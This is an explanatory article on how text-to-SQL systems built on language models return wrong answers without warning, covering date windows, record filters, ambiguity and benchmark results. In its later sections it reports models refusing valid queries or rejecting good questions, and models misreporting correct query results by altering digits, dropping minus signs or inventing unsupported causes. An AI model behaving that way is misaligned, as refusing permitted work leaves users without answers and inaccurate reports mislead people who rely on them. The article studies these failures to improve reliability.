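Dates without times can also put an event on the wrong side of a boundary. Another task from Tomitsuka and colleagues required models to work out whether customers were members when the company sent them a discount offer. Many runs used contract dates with no time of day. One such rule wrongly counted customers as members for 1,757 offers sent before their contract began that day and 790 sent after they cancelled that day. These errors are few compared with the 861,125 offers that did go to members, but some groups in the report contained only a few hundred offers.

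### Refunds and late records

The answer for a past month can change after the month ends. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes event time, which is when something happened, from the knowledge cutoff, which is the latest time by which the database must have recorded an event for a report to use it. This is different from a language model's knowledge cutoff, which is the point where its training data ends.

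If e is when a customer placed an order, r is when the database recorded it and k is the knowledge cutoff, a report for the window from t₀ to t₁ includes the order when:

t₀ ≤ e < t₁ and r ≤ k

Refunds need a further decision. Ben placed order 103 in February and got his 50 back on 3 March. The shop could subtract the refund from March, when it happened, or restate February, when the sale happened:

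| Rule for refunds | February revenue | March revenue so far | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract in the month of the refund | 150 | −30 | 120 |
| Subtract from the month of the sale | 100 | 20 | 120 |

Either rule can be right for a particular report, and both give the same total when the window includes both the sale and the refund. But if the shop restates the month of sale, February's revenue also depends on the knowledge cutoff. The correct answer is then 150 for someone asking on 2 March and 100 for someone asking on 10 March.

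A model can apply one of these rules without anyone noticing. Suppose it adds the filter `status = 'completed'` to exclude refunded orders from sales. The query then removes those orders from the month of sale and returns 100 for February. It would return 100 even if the user wanted the figure as it stood on 2 March, because the status column shows only each order's current state. To reproduce the earlier figure, the query needs the refund date.

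Late records cause a similar problem. Suppose the shop also sells at a market, and a tablet there records an order worth 25 on 27 February but does not upload it until 12 March. On 10 March, February has 4 orders worth 150. After the upload, it has 5 orders worth 175. A query that filters on the upload date would put the new order in March instead. If the table stores both dates, a query can reproduce the original figure by using the order date for the February window and including only records uploaded before 11 March:

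```sql
WHERE placed_at   >= '2026-02-01'
  AND placed_at   <  '2026-03-01'
  AND recorded_at <  '2026-03-11'
```

Zhu and colleagues treat late records as a normal part of a valid database. A query has to exclude those that arrived after its cutoff.

### Comparing an unfinished month with a full one

Suppose someone asks on 10 March how this month's sales compare with last month's. March's total covers less than ten days, while February's covers 28. Comparing the two totals, 20 from a single order in March and 150 in February, makes sales appear to have fallen by 87%.

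A fairer comparison uses the first nine complete days of each month. Those days had one order worth 60 in February and one worth 20 in March, so revenue fell by 67% and the number of orders did not change. February and March 2026 both begin on a Sunday, so the two periods contain the same days of the week. When comparing other months, a shop that sells more at weekends might need to adjust for a different mix of weekdays and weekends.

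Full months can differ in length too. March has 31 days, about 11% more than February, so a shop with steady daily sales would appear to grow. Even windows of the same length may not be comparable, because late records can leave the most recent days incomplete.

### How well models handle relative dates

Few text-to-SQL tests isolate the skill of choosing the right time window, but two benchmarks for time-series data (measurements taken over time) list temporal mistakes as a type of error. *TQTS-Bench* (2026) includes mistakes in locating the right time, while *TSSDA* (2026) uses a wider category that covers any faulty temporal structure or operation. In a sample of 300 *TSSDA* questions, temporal errors made up a larger share of failures for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, than for GPT-6.1 Sol. That comparison does not show how often either model would choose the wrong dates for "last month".

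*A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well models convert phrases into dates. Models had to find the time expressions in sentences from news articles and turn each into a half-open interval. The test set had 313 expressions, and a model got credit for an expression only if its interval matched exactly.

Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, got 38% right when it wrote the intervals itself and 49% when it wrote short pieces of code and a program calculated the dates. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the code method, and a much smaller model that Su and colleagues trained for the task scored 59%. The code prompt also explained the time concepts in detail, so code may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the result supports letting the model decide what a phrase means and leaving the date arithmetic to a program.

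The task is probably easier for a question like the shop's than these scores suggest. Su and colleagues examined 20 of the small model's errors and found that 70% came from failing to find a time expression at all. A model is less likely to miss the words "last month" in a one-line question. But some of the other errors, such as treating 2 November 1989 as the whole of 1989, would matter in a database query.

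*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) also provides indirect evidence. The study took 3,000 factual questions based on old news articles and replaced years such as "in 2019" with relative phrases such as "5 years ago". Depending on the model, this led to wrong answers on 28% to 50% of the questions it had answered correctly with the year. All six models could work out what year it had been five years earlier when asked directly, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining that step with recalling the fact. The models answered from memory, without a database, so the study does not measure how often they would write the wrong dates in a query.

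## Including the wrong records

A query can cover the right dates, count each order once and still include orders that the shop's staff would not call sales. A question's entity scope is the set of records that count as the thing it asks about. To apply that scope, a model has to turn a word such as "sale", "customer" or "school" into a filter. The shop could define February's sales in at least four ways:

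| Orders that count as sales | Orders included | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 102, 103, 104, 105 | 4 | 150 |
| All except refunded orders | 102, 104, 105 | 3 | 100 |
| All except test orders | 102, 103, 104 | 3 | 140 |
| All except refunded and test orders | 102, 104 | 2 | 90 |

Two of the definitions give the same count, so someone who saw only "3 sales" couldn't tell which order the query had left out. To drop both kinds of order, the query needs two more conditions:

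```sql
  AND status = 'completed'
  AND customer <> 'test account'
```

The second condition would also drop an order with no customer name, such as one from a guest without an account, because SQL treats any comparison with `NULL` as unknown.

### Why the schema often lacks the rule

The schema lists the `status` and `customer` columns, but only the staff may know that refunds and test orders don't count as sales, unless someone has recorded the rule in a semantic layer (a maintained set of metric definitions). Schemas often omit even the values a column can hold. Renggli and colleagues point out that a schema in database theory includes such constraints, but real table definitions and the versions put into prompts can leave them out.

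Take their `active` column again, with its codes T, F and S (suspended). If a table has 70 active people, 20 inactive and 10 suspended, a model asked for the inactive people could write any of these filters:

| Filter | People returned |
|---|---|
| `active = 'F'` | 20 |
| `active != 'T'` | 30 |
| `active = 'N'` | 0 |
| `active != 'Y'` | 100 |

The first two queries differ in whether they count suspended people as inactive. The other two test for Y or N, which the column doesn't contain, so one returns nobody and the other returns everyone, including active people.

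Documentation can also be wrong. Zhu and Choi found a table of people with a `professor` column and a `student` column. The documentation gave both columns the same code, 0 for a professor and 1 for a student. By that code, a person with 0 in the first column and 1 in the second would be both a professor and a student. In the data, a 1 in the `professor` column marks a professor.

A model may ignore a definition it has been given. One BIRD question asks what percentage of certain recipes are sodium-free, and its accompanying note defines sodium-free as a sodium value of 0. Zhu and Choi trained a version of Kimi K2.6 only to get the right results, and it counted every recipe with a value below 5. In a pilot study, they traced 8 of the model's 33 failures to ignored definitions. They then changed the training to penalise the model unless it turned each definition into a condition and checked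 its query against that condition. After that, 1 of 23 failures came from an ignored definition.

### Filters that people leave unsaid

A default filter is a condition that people in an organisation apply without mentioning it. For example, someone asking about schools would not think to add "but not school districts". BIRD's database of Californian schools contains both, distinguished by a column named `rtype`. Jin and Zhu found five questions about schools whose reference queries left out the condition `rtype = 'S'`, which keeps only the schools. Without it, a large district could top a ranking of schools. The benchmark's own documentation labelled the column "unuseful", so a model relying on that documentation might ignore it.

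Experts also leave out filters that are stated in the question, or give them the wrong value. One Spider 2.0-Snow question is about utility patents, which protect how an invention works rather than how it looks, but the reference query doesn't restrict the type of patent. In the BIRD question about men who posted tweets with over 1,000 likes, the original reference query used a threshold of 10. A reviewer can catch these mistakes by comparing the query with the question. A missing default filter is harder to spot because it isn't in the question either.

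### Records linked in the wrong way

Two tables can link the same people and things for different reasons. In a BIRD database from an online forum, the `posts` table records who owns each post and the `postHistory` table records who edited it. Jin and Zhu list six questions with phrases such as "posted by" whose reference queries looked up editors instead of owners. Those queries could attribute a post to someone who had only corrected a typo in it.

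A query can also check two facts about a record without checking that they belong together. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* describes a BIRD question that asks for the number of molecules with double-bonded oxygen. The reference query counts every molecule that contains an oxygen atom and a double bond, so it would include allyl alcohol, whose double bond joins two carbon atoms.

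### Names that match the wrong values

*AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about "New York City" when the database stores "NYC". A filter that uses the user's wording returns nothing. The error is harder to notice if the database contains both spellings. If 900 customers were listed under "NYC" and 100 under "New York City", the query would return a plausible count of 100 instead of 1,000.

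One word in a question can also cover several stored values. In Formula 1 results, a driver who finishes one lap behind the leader has the status "+1 Lap". Jin and Zhu found five BIRD questions whose reference queries left out these drivers, even though they had finished the race. If 20 drivers start a race, and 12 finish on the same lap as the leader and 5 finish one lap behind, the correct finishing rate is 85%. Leaving out the lapped drivers reduces it to 60%.

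A stored category can also be too broad. Another BIRD question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The reference query uses a column for K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten, so a school with a large kindergarten could wrongly come first. The note supplied with the question says that grades 1 to 12 "means K-12", so a model that followed it would make the same mistake.

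### Similar columns and vague words

A word in the question can match several columns. For a BIRD question that begins "Name schools in Riverside", filtering by district returns 6 rows, by city 7 and by county 60. In an example from Jin and Zhu, a question asks for a doctor's diagnosis, and the patient and examination tables both have a `Diagnosis` column. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* collected the choices that benchmark questions left open, and the largest group was about which column a phrase refers to.

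Other words have no column of their own but could refer to several calculations. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, point out that "highest sales" could mean the most orders, the most units sold, or the most revenue before or after discounts. If a shop sells 30 pens at 2 each and 10 mugs at 10 each, pens have the highest sales by quantity but mugs have the highest by revenue. Similarly, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that "required experience" is vague if a database of jobs lists both minimum and preferred years.

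### When the sentence has two readings

Ambiguity can also come from the grammar of the question. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, built a benchmark of ambiguous questions using a formal definition. Let f(s) be the set of queries that a question s could mean, treating two queries as different only if they return different results from the database. The question is ambiguous if:

|f(s)| ≥ 2

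The benchmark covers three types of ambiguity:

- **Scope:** It is unclear whether a word such as "each" applies to a group as a whole or to its members separately. If two gyms offer yoga and one of them also offers boxing, "What activities does each gym offer?" could ask for the activities they share, which is only yoga, or for a separate list for each gym.
- **Attachment:** It is unclear which words a phrase describes. In "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", the contract type could apply to both jobs or only to the editors. If 4 of 10 screenwriters and 2 of 6 editors have such contracts, a count would be 6 or 12.
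- **Vagueness:** A word could refer to more than one kind of thing in the database. "Who issued CD Special?" could ask for the bank, the branch or both.

Saparina and Lapata tested six models in 2024. The best, Llama 3 70B, returned every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions, even with a prompt that mentioned possible ambiguity. It also strongly favored certain readings, treating each member separately more than 80% of the time for scope questions and applying the phrase to both groups more than 97% of the time for attachment questions.

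Newer models also tend to answer only one reading of an ambiguous question. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two GPT-6 models (Sol and Luna) on 120 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions each. Even when a model could correctly answer a clear version of every reading, it returned queries for all of them only 12% to 28% of the time.

### When zero does not mean none

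When a question assumes something false, a database can give an answer that is true but misleading. Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, imagines someone asking a database which students failed a course in spring 1977. The system returns an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed and how many passed, and the system answers "no" and "zero". The user learns that the university didn't run the course that spring only after asking whether it did.

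Kaplan distinguishes a presupposition, which follows from every direct answer to a question, from a presumption, which follows from all but one. Asking how many people passed a course presumes that the course took place, because every answer except zero implies that it did. Someone who knew that the course had not run would already know that the answer was zero.

Kaplan built a system called CO-OP that looked for false presumptions when a query returned nothing. It split the question into parts and ran each part as a separate query. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", it checked, among other things, whether the database had any students, any linguistics courses and any Fs in those courses. If there were no linguistics courses, the system told the user so instead of answering "None".

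The same problem arises if someone at the shop asks how many umbrellas it sold in February and the query returns 0. That zero could mean three things:

- **None:** The shop stocks umbrellas but didn't sell any in February.
- **No such category:** The shop has never stocked umbrellas.
- **Not recorded:** The shop sells umbrellas at a market but doesn't enter those sales in the database.

A check like Kaplan's can tell the first two apart by searching the full product list for umbrellas. It can't find sales that nobody recorded, so someone has to know how the shop collects its data.

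*Failures in Natural Language Systems* (Mays, 1980) separates assumptions about a database's contents from assumptions about its structure. The contents can change, so a missing course may be added later, but "Which faculty take courses?" fails for as long as the database allows only students to take courses. Mays suggested replying with what the structure does contain, for example that faculty teach courses. *ABISS* (2026) calls a question unanswerable if no query can fulfil it, for example because the database has no table or column for the people the question asks about. It treats missing information about the user as ambiguity, so "Sales in my region" is ambiguous, with a valid query for every region the user might mean.

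One BIRD question asks how many products the company has discontinued, but the database doesn't record whether a product is still on sale. Zhu and Choi removed the question from their corrected dataset, along with others that the data couldn't answer. These made up 1.5% of the questions they checked. A model that tries to answer anyway has to use a substitute, such as the number of products with no recent orders. CO-OP's check would not catch this error because it ran only when a query returned nothing, and the substitute could return any number.

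### What current models do with such questions

Lin and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,800 questions with deliberate flaws, such as contradictions, missing data and ambiguity, and on the 1,800 original questions. They used three prompts:

| What the prompt said about flaws | Flawed questions that models recognised | Original questions that received a query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 99% |
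| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% |
| The question is flawed | 93% | 52% |

With the first prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 did best but recognised only 49% of the flawed questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 42%. The last prompt made many models reject good questions too, and Qwen3.5-397B wrote queries for fewer than 1% of the original questions. Some rejections may have been justified, since about half the originals came from BIRD, and Jin and Zhu found ambiguity in 78 of the 498 BIRD questions they audited.

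Lin and colleagues analysed 8,000 cases in which models failed to handle a flaw properly and found unsupported assumptions in 73% of them. One question asked how many serious allergies a patient had, although the database didn't record severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the allergy descriptions for "serious" or "severe" and treated the question as answerable. GPT-5.4 output a warning that the data had no severity field but still counted all the patient's allergies. A user shown only that count would not see the warning. ChatGLM-5.1 declined to write a query.

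Models can also wrongly conclude that data is missing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to write a query for the year Roma hosted the Olympic Games because the city did not appear in the sample rows it was given. The full table could contain cities that the sample did not, so the model should have run the query.

Models recognise some flaws in questions much more easily than others. When the prompt warned of possible errors, they recognised 97% of questions that contradicted themselves and 86% of those that needed facts from outside the database, but only 24% of ambiguous ones. *Query Carefully* (2025) also reports difficulty detecting questions with missing values or ambiguous columns and values. A contradiction is visible in the question itself, but "How many sales did we make last month?" looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about the refund or the test account.

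## When the model reads the table or reports the result itself

Even when a system has the right dates and records, the language model may count or add up rows by reading them instead of running a query. Or it may change a result the database computed correctly while writing the answer.

### Counting rows by reading them

A correct query is as accurate on ten million rows as on ten, because the database tests every row against the filter. A model that counts by generating text has to keep track of how many matching rows it has seen.

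Small lapses add up. If a model handles each row correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it handles all n rows correctly is:

pⁿ

If a model handles each row correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has a 90% chance of handling every row correctly in a 100-row table, but only a 37% chance in a 1,000-row table. Real mistakes are not independent, and two can cancel out, but a longer table still gives the model more chances to make one.

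*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points to another cause. Language models rely on attention, which combines information from different places in a text as a weighted average, and an average doesn't record how many values went into it. For example, two orders worth 60 and 30 have the same average as a single order worth 45.

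Averages also handle repeats badly. Let o be the weighted average of the records so far and D their total weight. If a record with value v and weight w appears again, the average changes to o′, where:

o′ − o = w / (D + w) × (v − o)

The change is zero only if v already equals the average, but a count of different customers should not change when Ana's name appears a second time. This argument applies to one averaging step, and a model can partly get around this limitation by writing out a running tally.

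Models can also make counting and arithmetic errors. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a model that went through a table row by row and counted 29 empty cells instead of 26 because it treated some filled cells as empty. In another case, a model listed the 14 numbers it had to average but gave the average as 3,399.74 instead of 3,685.45.

### How accuracy falls as tables grow

Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *TABLEROUTE*, measured direct reading with three 2024 models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They measured table size in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Average accuracy was 76.3% on tables of up to 2,048 tokens, 67.4% on medium-sized ones and 63.9% on those over 6,144 tokens. The fall depended heavily on what the question required:

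| Hardest step in the question | Up to 2,048 tokens | Over 6,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading values from a column | 78.5% | 68.7% |
| Filtering rows | 77.9% | 61.0% |
| Sorting | 78.1% | 64.8% |
| Aggregating | 74.7% | 44.9% |

Performance on arithmetic fell even further, by 36 percentage points, although the sample had only 102 such cases. Some of the decline may be due to harder questions, because many of the larger tables came from a second dataset.

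*Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) avoided that problem by testing direct reading and SQL on the same questions. On tables with at least 100 rows, GPT-4o got 28.9% right by reading and Gemini 2.5 Flash got less than 15%, while SQL reached 62.9%. A hundred rows is not many, since a busy shop could take that many orders in a day.

The advantage of SQL depended on tidy columns. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote each table so that some of its columns became sentences in a single text column, with the facts unchanged. These are the results over all their questions, on short and long tables:

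| Method | Original columns | Some columns turned into sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the table | 45.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the table | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| A model writes one SQL query | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| XiYan, a system that compares several SQL queries | 69.6% | 24.1% |

SQL can't easily filter or add up values written inside sentences, so having the model read the table directly can work better for a spreadsheet full of notes.

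### Giving the model the totals

A model that reads a table can fail because it doesn't have the rows it needs, or because it has them and miscounts. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by giving each model all the rows that determined the answer to each of 45 questions, 41 counts and 4 sums. Adding statistics that a program had computed from the table raised accuracy from 40.0% to 80.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.8% to 71.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.7% to 93.3% for Qwen3.5-9B.

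The gains from the added statistics show that the two older models often had every row they needed and still got the total wrong. Those statistics could include the answer itself, so the gains aren't evidence that the models reasoned better. All three models are small, and the newest needed much less help.

Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison on much longer lists of records, using two mid-sized open models from 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B. In each of the 174 tasks, the model had to choose between two answers based on a figure, such as how many different users had reported an error. When the models read the records and answered directly, Qwen got 28.7% of the tasks right and Gemma got 43.1%. When a program supplied an estimate of the figure, Qwen got 92.0% and Gemma got 99.4%.

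Those numbers exaggerate the difference, because 80 of the tasks exceeded a limit of 150,000 tokens and counted as failures for direct reading. On the 94 tasks that fit, the best reading method scored 57.4% with Qwen and 79.8% with Gemma, compared with 96.8% and 100% when the models were supplied with the figure. Guessing between two answers would get about half right, so Qwen gained little from reading the records. The program had an advantage, because it used the dataset's own labels and didn't have to interpret the text. In a separate test on 1,200 tasks, both models got every answer right when they wrote code and ran it.

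### Newer models with and without code

Frontier models also miscount when they read long inputs. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 questions from OOLONG-Synth, a benchmark that requires models to combine information from long lists of records, with inputs of about 128,000 tokens each. The model got 64% right by reading directly and between 70% and 86% when it worked through the input with tools. The best set-up cost $0.22 per question, compared with $0.69 for direct reading.

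*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5, which scored 59.2% by reading the input and 81.4% with an agent system on 199 OOLONG questions. The inputs ranged from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, so the longest were too long for the model to read at once. The records are texts such as news articles and user comments, so some errors may come from misreading a record rather than miscounting.

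Tidier records give a better idea of what happens with business data. In *User as Code* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read raw records and answered questions that required counting, filtering and grouping. It answered every question correctly with up to 100 records, but only 90% with 200 or 500. When it could run Python on the same data, it made no mistakes at any size.

*SciTaRC* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables in scientific papers, found that Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were about as accurate on tables with more than 400 cells as on smaller ones, while the accuracy of the smaller Gemma-3-27B fell by 41.4 percentage points. However, a table with 400 cells has only 40 rows if it has ten columns. Code makes the arithmetic exact, but the model still has to choose the right steps. On questions that needed a long chain of operations, accuracy fell by 29.8% when models wrote programs and by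 23.2% when they reasoned in words.

### Copying a result into a sentence

A model can misreport a number even when the query returned the right one. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* tested two agents on a database of 8.6 million crime records from Chicago. Both used gpt-oss-120b, an open model released by OpenAI in 2025, to write the queries and summarise the results. In one case, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the answer gave 2,158,806. The difference is only 91 arrests, so a reader would have to check the query's result to notice it.

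When the result was a single whole number of at least 1,000, only 47% of answers (399 of 849) repeated it exactly. This is a strict test, since "about 2.2 million" would fail it, but an LLM judge gave answers with changed digits only 1 or 2 points out of 5.

The 47% combines two very different periods:

| Runs, in the order they took place | Exact copies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, all 20 runs | 82 of 406 | 20% |
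| Second agent, first 7 runs | 28 of 154 | 18% |
| Second agent, last 13 runs | 289 of 289 | 100% |

The errors stopped partway through a set of five runs that used the same agent, prompt and code. The judge's average score for the answers rose from 2.75 in the first two runs to 4.03 in the last three. The company that hosted the model may have changed how it ran the model, but the researchers could not confirm this. Someone who tested the system only during the later runs would have concluded that it copied numbers perfectly.

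The model that wrote the agents' answers also received only the first ten rows of each result, although some correct results had as many as 77. If a query lists 77 neighbourhoods in alphabetical order, a model that receives only the first ten can't identify which has the most crime.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DataSTORM*, found reporting errors with stronger models. Their system uses GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to research a topic in a database and write a long report about it. One of the researchers checked 50 numerical claims from 18 reports about armed conflicts, and scored the query and the reported number separately:

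| Check | Correct | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the query answer its question? | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Does the number match the query's result? | 86% | 4% | 10% |

The system misreported the query results for five of the 50 numbers, although the check found no query that was clearly wrong. The system already had a step in which a model compares each section of the report with its sources, and these errors remained after that review. With only 50 claims, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%.

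### Errors in the words around a number

The model that writes the answer often does some arithmetic itself, such as working out a percentage change from two totals. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested this with small models. Mistral-7B, from 2023, got 29% of its financial calculations right. It reported a fall from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion as a rise of 6.83%, when the correct change was −9.44%. Ministral 3 8B, a newer model, got 72% right, but it dropped the minus sign from every change it got wrong, so −11.30 became 11.30.

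Percentages are easy to misreport even when the arithmetic is right. If the shop's refund rate goes from 25% to 30%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, or 20%. Reporting that refunds "rose by 5%" implies a new rate of 26.25%. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which classifies the reasoning errors of AI agents, gives the example of a report that an error rate "increased 200%", which would triple it, when the correct figure is 20%.

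A result can also lose its unit. If the shop's database stores values in cents, February's total is 15,000, and an answer of "15,000 euros" is a hundred times too high. The query's result may contain only the number and a column name like `total`, neither of which gives the unit. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. Refund rates of 10.4% and 10.6% become 10% and 11%, which makes a gap of 0.2 percentage points look five times as large.

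Models sometimes divide by the wrong quantity. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) describes a task to calculate a company's operating cash flow per dollar of one kind of deferred revenue. The right calculation was $945 million divided by $1.76 billion, or about 54 cents. A model divided by a different revenue figure, $16 billion, which gives about 6 cents.

A model goes further beyond the data when it explains a result. The shop's revenue in the first nine days of March was 67% lower than in the same days of February, but the query's result contains only the two totals. If the model adds that customers were saving money after the holidays, it has invented a reason. *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (2026) reports that its system correctly answered only about 31% of the causal questions in FeTaQA, a benchmark that asks for answers in full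 sentences. The system tended to give superficial explanations that the table did not support.

### Letting a program insert the number

The simplest way to prevent copying errors is to stop the model from writing the number. The model writes a sentence with placeholders, and a program fills them in from the query's result:

```text
You had {order_count} orders in February, worth {total_value}.
```

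The program can also add the unit, apply a fixed rounding rule, and calculate a percentage change from the two totals if the answer needs one. *FinVeriQA* takes this approach and uses code to compute every number it displays.

A weaker alternative is to let the model write the whole answer and then check that every number in it appears in the result. The Chicago researchers propose this as future work. The check would have caught 2,158,806, but it would also reject a sensibly rounded number or a correctly calculated percentage unless it allowed for them.

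Neither method checks the meaning of the sentence. For a result of 4 orders worth 150 euros, they would handle these answers differently:

| Wrong answer | Checking the numbers | Inserting the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| "5 orders worth 150 euros" | catches it | prevents it |
| "150 orders worth 4 euros" | misses it | fails if the model swaps the placeholders |
| "4 customers spent 150 euros" | misses it | fails |
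| "4 orders worth 150 euros, thanks to the new website" | misses it | fails |

A program will also insert a wrong result, such as a total inflated by fan-out. Even correct numbers may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues found that, without a step to keep queries consistent, two queries in the same report could use different columns to define "political violence". Comparing the two counts would be misleading even if a program had inserted both.

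Text written by a program can be wrong too. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that had a limit of ten results and returned the message "Found 10 document(s)" to a model, whatever the real number of matches. Another tool searched only the first million characters of each field, so it reported no match for a term that began 72 characters past that limit. If a shop's reporting tool stopped at 1,000 rows and printed "1,000 orders found", a program would copy that number into the answer even if there were more orders.

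## How common silent errors are and whether people notice them

The best models now answer most benchmark questions correctly. When they get one wrong, the query usually still runs, so the database gives no warning.

### Accuracy in late 2026

*AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark* (Sarı, 2026) tested 83 models on questions from BIRD. In the November results, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the reference result on 444 of 506 scored questions, or about 88%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 86%, Gemini 4 Argon 79% and the low-cost Muse Ember 41%.

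Each model first had to choose the right database from 11, and it could inspect tables and run trial queries before answering. Sarı withheld the notes that BIRD supplies with its questions, because they can reveal which database to choose. With the notes, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.2%.

The 88% leaves out some failures. The test had 759 questions, and Sarı excluded 236 from the main score because a panel of five models judged their reference queries to be broken. The score for Opus 5.5 covers only 506 of the remaining 523, because it also excludes questions where a model chose the wrong database or left no answer. A user would consider a number from the wrong database wrong, and counting all 17 of these questions as failures would lower the model's accuracy to 85%.

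The same rule means models answer different sets of questions. Before Sarı removed the broken references, 22% of Claude Opus 5's scored questions came from the group where choosing a database was hardest, compared with 8% for Nova Lite, a much weaker model.

On BIRD's own leaderboard, systems don't have to choose a database and can use the notes. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes more than 12,751 questions over 95 databases and gives a human score of 92.96%, set by data engineers and database students. Google's Gemini-SQL2 took first place in 2026 with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. Google's earlier score of 76.13% was on BIRD's separate track for single models, which Google Cloud says restricts complex preprocessing,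 retrieval and agents.

Two other benchmarks are closer to work in a large company. Spider 2.0-Snow requires queries in Snowflake's version of SQL over large, complex databases. LiveSQLBench began with 270 tasks, of which 180 only read data and 90 involved managing the database. A later version uses databases with about 1,000 columns each and tests whether models adapt when business rules change.

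| Test | What the system has to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD leaderboard | Query a given database, with notes | 80.0%, Gemini-SQL2 |
| Sarı's test | Choose a BIRD database and query it, without notes | 88%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow, 113 questions | Query large databases in Snowflake | 62%, GPT-5.5 |

These scores can't be ranked against each other, because the tests differ in their questions, the help provided and the models covered. They also handle faulty reference queries differently. Sarı removed questions with suspect references, while a correct answer on the BIRD leaderboard can lose credit if the reference is wrong. Benchmark scores also don't show how often a company's staff get wrong numbers. LiveSQLBench, for instance, deliberately uses unambiguous requests, unlike "How many sales did we make last month?"

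### Queries that fail and queries that run

Two figures are enough to work out how many wrong queries give no error message. If v is the share of queries that run and a is the share that return the right result, then v − a is the share that run and return the wrong result. Dividing by all the wrong queries gives the silent share:

s = (v − a) / (1 − a)

In the Spider 2.0-Snow test by Chen and colleagues, 90% of GPT-5.5's wrong queries were valid. They also tested two weaker models, and then gave all three models hints learned from earlier mistakes. Their figures give this split:

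| Model | Right | Valid but wrong | Invalid | Valid share of wrong queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-2.0-lite | 29% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 32% | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 34% | 4% | 90% |
| Doubao-2.0-lite with hints | 49% | 47% | 4% | 93% |
| GPT-5 with hints | 59% | 40% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 with hints | 79% | 21% | 0% | 100% |

Without hints, about a third of each model's queries were valid but wrong. GPT-5.5 got twice as many right as Doubao, entirely because fewer of its queries were invalid.

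The hints made every model more accurate, but they also raised the share of GPT-5's queries that were valid but wrong from 32% to 40%. Some queries that Snowflake would have rejected probably became valid without becoming correct. Users would get more correct answers, but also more wrong answers that look right. The hints came from the same 113 questions, so the accuracy gains would be smaller on new ones. A few valid queries may also have failed while running, which would make the share of silent errors slightly lower than these figures.

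Sarı's test had similar results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model. Its queries missed the reference result 346 times, and only five of those queries failed to run. But a jury of models reviewed 314 of the misses and accepted 144 as correct, classed 105 as errors and left 65 undecided. If only the 105 errors and the five failed queries are counted as wrong, 95% of the wrong queries ran.

Older systems show the same pattern. *SQLBench* (2024) found that stronger models wrote fewer queries that failed to run, and a larger share of their errors were wrong results. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of CodeS, an earlier text-to-SQL model. On the BIRD benchmark, 658 of CodeS's 667 wrong queries (98.7%) had errors of meaning that a database cannot detect.

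### Which mistakes are most common

The largest hand-sorted collection of text-to-SQL errors comes from older models. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025) collected 4,602 failed queries that four systems, using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, had written for BIRD or for Spider, an easier benchmark. Three of the researchers sorted the errors into 27 types, which took about 840 hours of work.

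Some queries had failed only because of a faulty reference or an unclear question. Without those, the counts add up to 3,655 errors, and one query could contain several:

| Kind of error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid SQL, or a table or column that doesn't exist | calling a function the database doesn't have | 11% |
| Faulty logic, whatever the question | dividing whole numbers, so that 1.416 becomes 1 | 2% |
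| Conflict with how the database stores its data | filtering for a value the column never contains | 13% |
| Mismatch with the question | using the wrong table | 31% |
| Rare, or too badly wrong to classify | a query that needs a complete rewrite | 43% |

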